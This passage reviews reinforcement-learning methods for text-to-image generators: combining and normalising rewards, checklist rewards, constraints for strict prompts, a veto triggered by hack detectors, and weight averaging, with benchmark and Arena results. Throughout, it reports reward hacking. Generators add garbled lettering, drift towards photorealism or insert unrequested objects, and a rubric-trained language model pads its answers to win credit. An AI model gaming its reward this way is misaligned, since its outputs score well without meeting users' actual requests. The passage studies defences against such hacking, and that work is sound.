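They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with FIRM-Gen-8B as the scorer, and separately with the general-purpose VLM from which they had built it.

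| Scorer used in training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | TIIF | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 84.08 | 70.17 | 60.71 | 64.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.76 | 86.87 | 75.99 | 67.17 | 74.50 |
| FIRM-Gen-8B | 0.77 | 87.16 | 77.12 | 69.56 | 76.22 |

The untrained VLM produced most of the improvement on every benchmark, and FIRM-Gen-8B added at most another 2.4 points. In editing, the specialised scorer mattered more, raising the GEdit-Bench score by 0.30, compared with 0.15 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhao and colleagues compared reward formulas only for editing, so the table doesn't show how much the generation formula contributed.

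### Rewards on different scales

Adding rewards also gives too much weight to those whose scores vary most. If preference scores in a group of images have a standard deviation of 2, and the share of checklist questions each image passes has a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum will rank the images almost entirely by preference.

Ordinary GRPO normalises the sum of the rewards, which doesn't help. Liu, Dong and colleagues point out that this also discards information. With two answers and two pass/fail rewards, if the first answer fails both tests, the second gets the same advantage whether it passes one or both. Their method normalises each reward separately before adding, so passing both tests earns twice the advantage of passing one.

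Rewards can conflict even when their scales are equal. In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards. Most images provide information about only one or two of them; a picture of a cat, for example, provides none about lettering. In 80% of the batches they measured, the update from a weighted sum of the rewards worked against at least one of them.

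Suppose the gradients of two rewards point 120 degrees apart and the first is three times as long as the second. Following their sum lowers the second reward, because the longer gradient outweighs the shorter one. Scaling both gradients to the same length before adding them gives a direction that raises both rewards. MARBLE uses this idea to balance its rewards, and updates the balance at regular intervals. With MARBLE, all five rewards improved together, and training ran at 97% of its normal speed.

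Balancing rewards keeps one from dominating another, but it can't correct errors in the rewards. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues recalculated the balance at every step, visual artifacts could appear late in training while average scores were still rising.

More rewards may not help if they share the same errors. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward together, with weights that evened out their scales. A VLM judge preferred the trained model's images to the original model's only 38.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% after training on PickScore alone. For FLUX.1-dev, training on all four rewards gave a win rate of 51.0%. Averaging cancels errors that differ between scorers, but Ban, Xie and colleagues conclude that all four favour visual appeal, and summing them strengthens that shared bias. A second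 reward is more useful when it measures something the first does not.

Combining different kinds of reward can also slow training. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), training on CLIP, HPS v2.1 and GenEval together slowed progress on each, as expected when the three partly conflict.

### Checklists as rewards

A checklist can supply the missing information about content. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the VLM o4-mini to write ten yes/no criteria for each prompt and then check every image against them. The criteria can cover realism and style as well as objects, counts and lettering. The reward is the share of criteria the image meets.

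They compared this reward with others on four generators. The table gives GenEval scores.

| Generator | Before RL | Trained on HPS v2 | Trained on RubricRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 (autoregressive) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 (autoregressive) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A reward that checks objects and counts should raise GenEval scores, so these results provide little evidence about the images' appearance. Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose the best image for each of 100 prompts, and the participants chose RubricRL's most often.

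Ten annotators checked 1,000 of the criteria. They found that 98.1% fitted the prompt and fewer than 1% contained an invented requirement. The VLM's verdicts matched theirs in 94.8% of cases.

Despite that high average, the VLM systematically miscounted tangled or overlapping objects, such as zebras standing in front of one another, especially in poor images. Phi3's counting score rose from 0.46 to 0.61, but the score of the much smaller Qwen2.5, which draws worse images, stayed at 0.25. Feng and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's lack of improvement to the VLM's miscounting. The weakest generators may therefore get the least reliable checklist scores.

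A checklist also rewards only what it lists. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained language model beat its original version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost to it when they compared overall quality without the rubric. The rubric gave more credit for covering every point than it took away for wordiness, factual errors or irrelevant material. Image generators can have the same problem. When Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained FLUX.2 only on a checklist of requested content, a VLM judge preferred its images to the original model's just 36.6% of the time.

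Ban, Xie and colleagues therefore paired their checklist with PickScore and normalised the two scores separately. On FLUX.1-dev, the checklist score rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by only 6.8% and lowered PickScore. The separate normalisation may have contributed little to these gains, since the generator trained this way beat one trained on a plain weighted sum in only 51.3% of comparisons.

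People confirmed the main result on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 1,899 votes. They preferred the combination 70.2% of the time over the four-reward mixture, 56.2% over training on PickScore alone, and 55.9% over the untrained generator.

Two variations suggest why the combination works. Counting "is the cat black?" as a separate question even when there is no cat made the reward worse, and the resulting generator won only 45.8% of comparisons with the full method. Replacing PickScore with a second checklist about beauty was also slightly worse and took about ten times as much computation. Yes/no questions suit requirements an image either meets or doesn't, while human comparisons seem to capture appearance better.

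### Constraints for strict prompts

Neither reward in this pairing discourages unrequested additions, however. Ban, Hsu and colleagues found that generators trained this way still sometimes insert extra objects that make the requested ideas easier to recognise. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

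Their recipe for FLUX.2 has four parts:

1. A preference reward scores overall appeal. They ran the recipe once with their Arena reward model and once with PickScore.
2. A faithfulness checklist asks whether the requested content is present, with about 18 questions per prompt.
3. A constraint checklist asks whether the image avoids what it should leave out. One standard question is whether it is free of prominent objects, scenery or decoration that the prompt did not request. This reward applies only to strict prompts.
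4. Detectors look for specific hacks and can cancel the preference reward.

A language model labels each prompt in advance as strict, neutral or open. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open and leaves the generator free to invent a setting. About 31% of the 10,000 training prompts were strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 other prompts without seeing the model's labels and agreed with it on strict versus not strict 89.5% of the time, so roughly one prompt in ten may get the wrong treatment.

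The recipe normalises each reward over the whole batch and adds the results with equal weights. It then computes each image's advantage by subtracting the group's mean from the image's combined score and dividing by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch. In ordinary GRPO, tiny score differences within a group of nearly identical images can produce a full-sized update, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation prevents this.

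The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred each trained generator's images to those of the untrained FLUX.2. Each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints.

| Training reward | With the Arena reward model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| The same, with constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 |
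| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Strict-prompt constraints, with detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Strict-prompt constraints, with detectors as a veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| Average of the strict-prompt and veto models | 0.660 | 0.626 |

The 95% intervals on these figures are about ±2.5 points, but they account only for the choice of prompts. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed, so a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance in training.

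Limiting the constraints to strict prompts helped with both preference rewards. With PickScore, applying them to every prompt was worse than using none. In one example, constraining every prompt turned a harmless background into a flat white field.

The benefit of having constraints at all is less certain. The paper's text reports gains of 7.1 points with the Arena reward model and 4.9 with PickScore, but its table gives 5.3 and 0.4. When GPT-5.4 judged the same generators, the gains were 0.4 and 7.4 points, so each judge found a clear benefit in only one of the two runs.

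### The veto

The researchers examined 205 failures of their best generator at this stage and found two recurring hacks: unrequested garbled lettering and a drift towards photorealism.

The lettering detector checks a single image for misspelled, meaningless or endlessly repeated text. Photographic drift is harder to judge from one image, so the second detector compares the image with one that the untrained generator made for the same prompt and picks the more photorealistic of the two. It compares them in both orders and runs only when the prompt calls for a style other than photography.

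Let z be an image's normalised preference reward. Let v be 1 if a relevant detector finds a hack and 0 if none does. The preference reward that enters training is

z − v · max(z, 0)

A striking poster with z = 1.5 gets a reward of 0 if its lettering is garbled and 1.5 if the lettering is correct. An unattractive image with garbled lettering and z = −0.8 stays at −0.8. The formula only removes positive preference rewards and adds no bonus for avoiding a hack.

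An alternative is to treat "no hack found" as one more reward, but Ban, Hsu and colleagues avoided this because the generator could then earn reward merely by passing the detectors' checks. Normalisation could make matters worse. Suppose 10% of a batch has garbled lettering. If the detector's outputs are normalised like the other rewards, clean images get +0.33 and garbled ones get −3.0. A dull but clean image with a preference reward of −1.0 then totals −0.67, while a garbled poster with a preference reward of +1.5 totals −1.5. The penalty grows as the hack becomes rarer, and a generator could avoid it by leaving out lettering altogether, even where the prompt asks for some.

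In the ablation, the veto did much better than the added reward. With the Arena reward model, the veto won 63.5% of comparisons, against 52.6% for the added reward. With PickScore, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. These gaps are much larger than the differences between most other variants, and the veto also did better in both cases when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

The veto gives only partial protection. The garbled poster in the example ends up at 0 and still outranks the dull clean image at −1.0. Its points from the two checklists also still count. If the other images in its group are poor, training can still reinforce it.

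The detectors also did not raise the overall win rate, which was 0.635 with them and 0.642 without. They seem to have changed which comparisons the generator won. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%, and faithfulness for 16%, up from 9%. But the generator also lost clearly on 234 of the 1,000 test prompts, up from 204 without the detectors. Counting garbled and wrongly photographic images in both sets would test more directly whether the detectors worked.

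Detectors also cover only hacks that someone has already seen. The researchers had to finish one training run, study its failures, write the questions and train again. The veto removes the reward gained from two known exploits but leaves the preference model's other errors in place, so the second run could develop a new exploit that neither detector catches.

### Averaging two trained models

The generators trained with and without the veto failed on different prompts. Of their 204 and 234 clear losses, they shared only 92. Ban, Hsu and colleagues combined them by averaging their weights. Each run had trained only LoRA weights, and the combined change is

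ΔW = ½·ΔW₁ + ½·ΔW₂

where ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes from the two runs. This requires no further training.

The average of the generators with and without the veto won 66.0% of comparisons with the Arena reward model and 62.6% with PickScore, more than either generator alone in both cases. It won on 56% of the prompts that only the generator without the veto had lost, and on 40% of those that only the generator with the veto had lost.

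One possible explanation is that both runs learned some of the same improvements, but each also learned its own flaws. Averaging the two models would keep the shared changes at full strength and halve the others. It should then do little against a hack that both runs learned. Consistent with this, the averaged model won only 30% of the time on prompts where both original models had lost.

As a control, the researchers averaged two checkpoints from the same run, which gave 0.644 and 0.561. They conclude that the benefit comes from combining different reward recipes. But two checkpoints from one run are much more alike than two separate runs, so the control doesn't show that the recipes have to differ. Averaging two runs with the same rewards and different random seeds would test whether they do.

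The improvement also appeared on 791 prompts not used to choose checkpoints, where the averaged model won 60.1% of comparisons and each parent won 56.3%.

### Votes from Arena users

In the most important test, Ban, Hsu and colleagues entered their generators in Arena's blind comparisons, where people, not a VLM, judge the images. FLUX.2 scored 1133 before training, 1190 after training without detectors, and 1202 after averaging. The first and last scores have margins of error of about 14 and 13 points. On the usual Elo scale, the 69-point gap between them means the final model would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. The 12-point gain from averaging is too small to show that users noticed the difference.

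The same approach improved Ideogram 4, raising its score from 1204 (±4) to 1224 (±13), which is equivalent to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. The researchers used no detectors in this run because they saw no clear hacks, but they kept the lettering reward because post-training without it had damaged the generator's lettering. In the VLM's comparisons, adding both checklists raised the win rate against Ideogram 4 before post-training from 26.6% to 55.3%.

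These votes are better evidence of real improvement than the automatic scores. However, the Arena reward model was trained on earlier votes from the same site, so people with other tastes or other kinds of prompts might see a smaller difference. The researchers also didn't enter a generator trained on preferences alone, so the votes show that the whole recipe works, but the evidence for each checklist and for the veto still comes from VLM judges.
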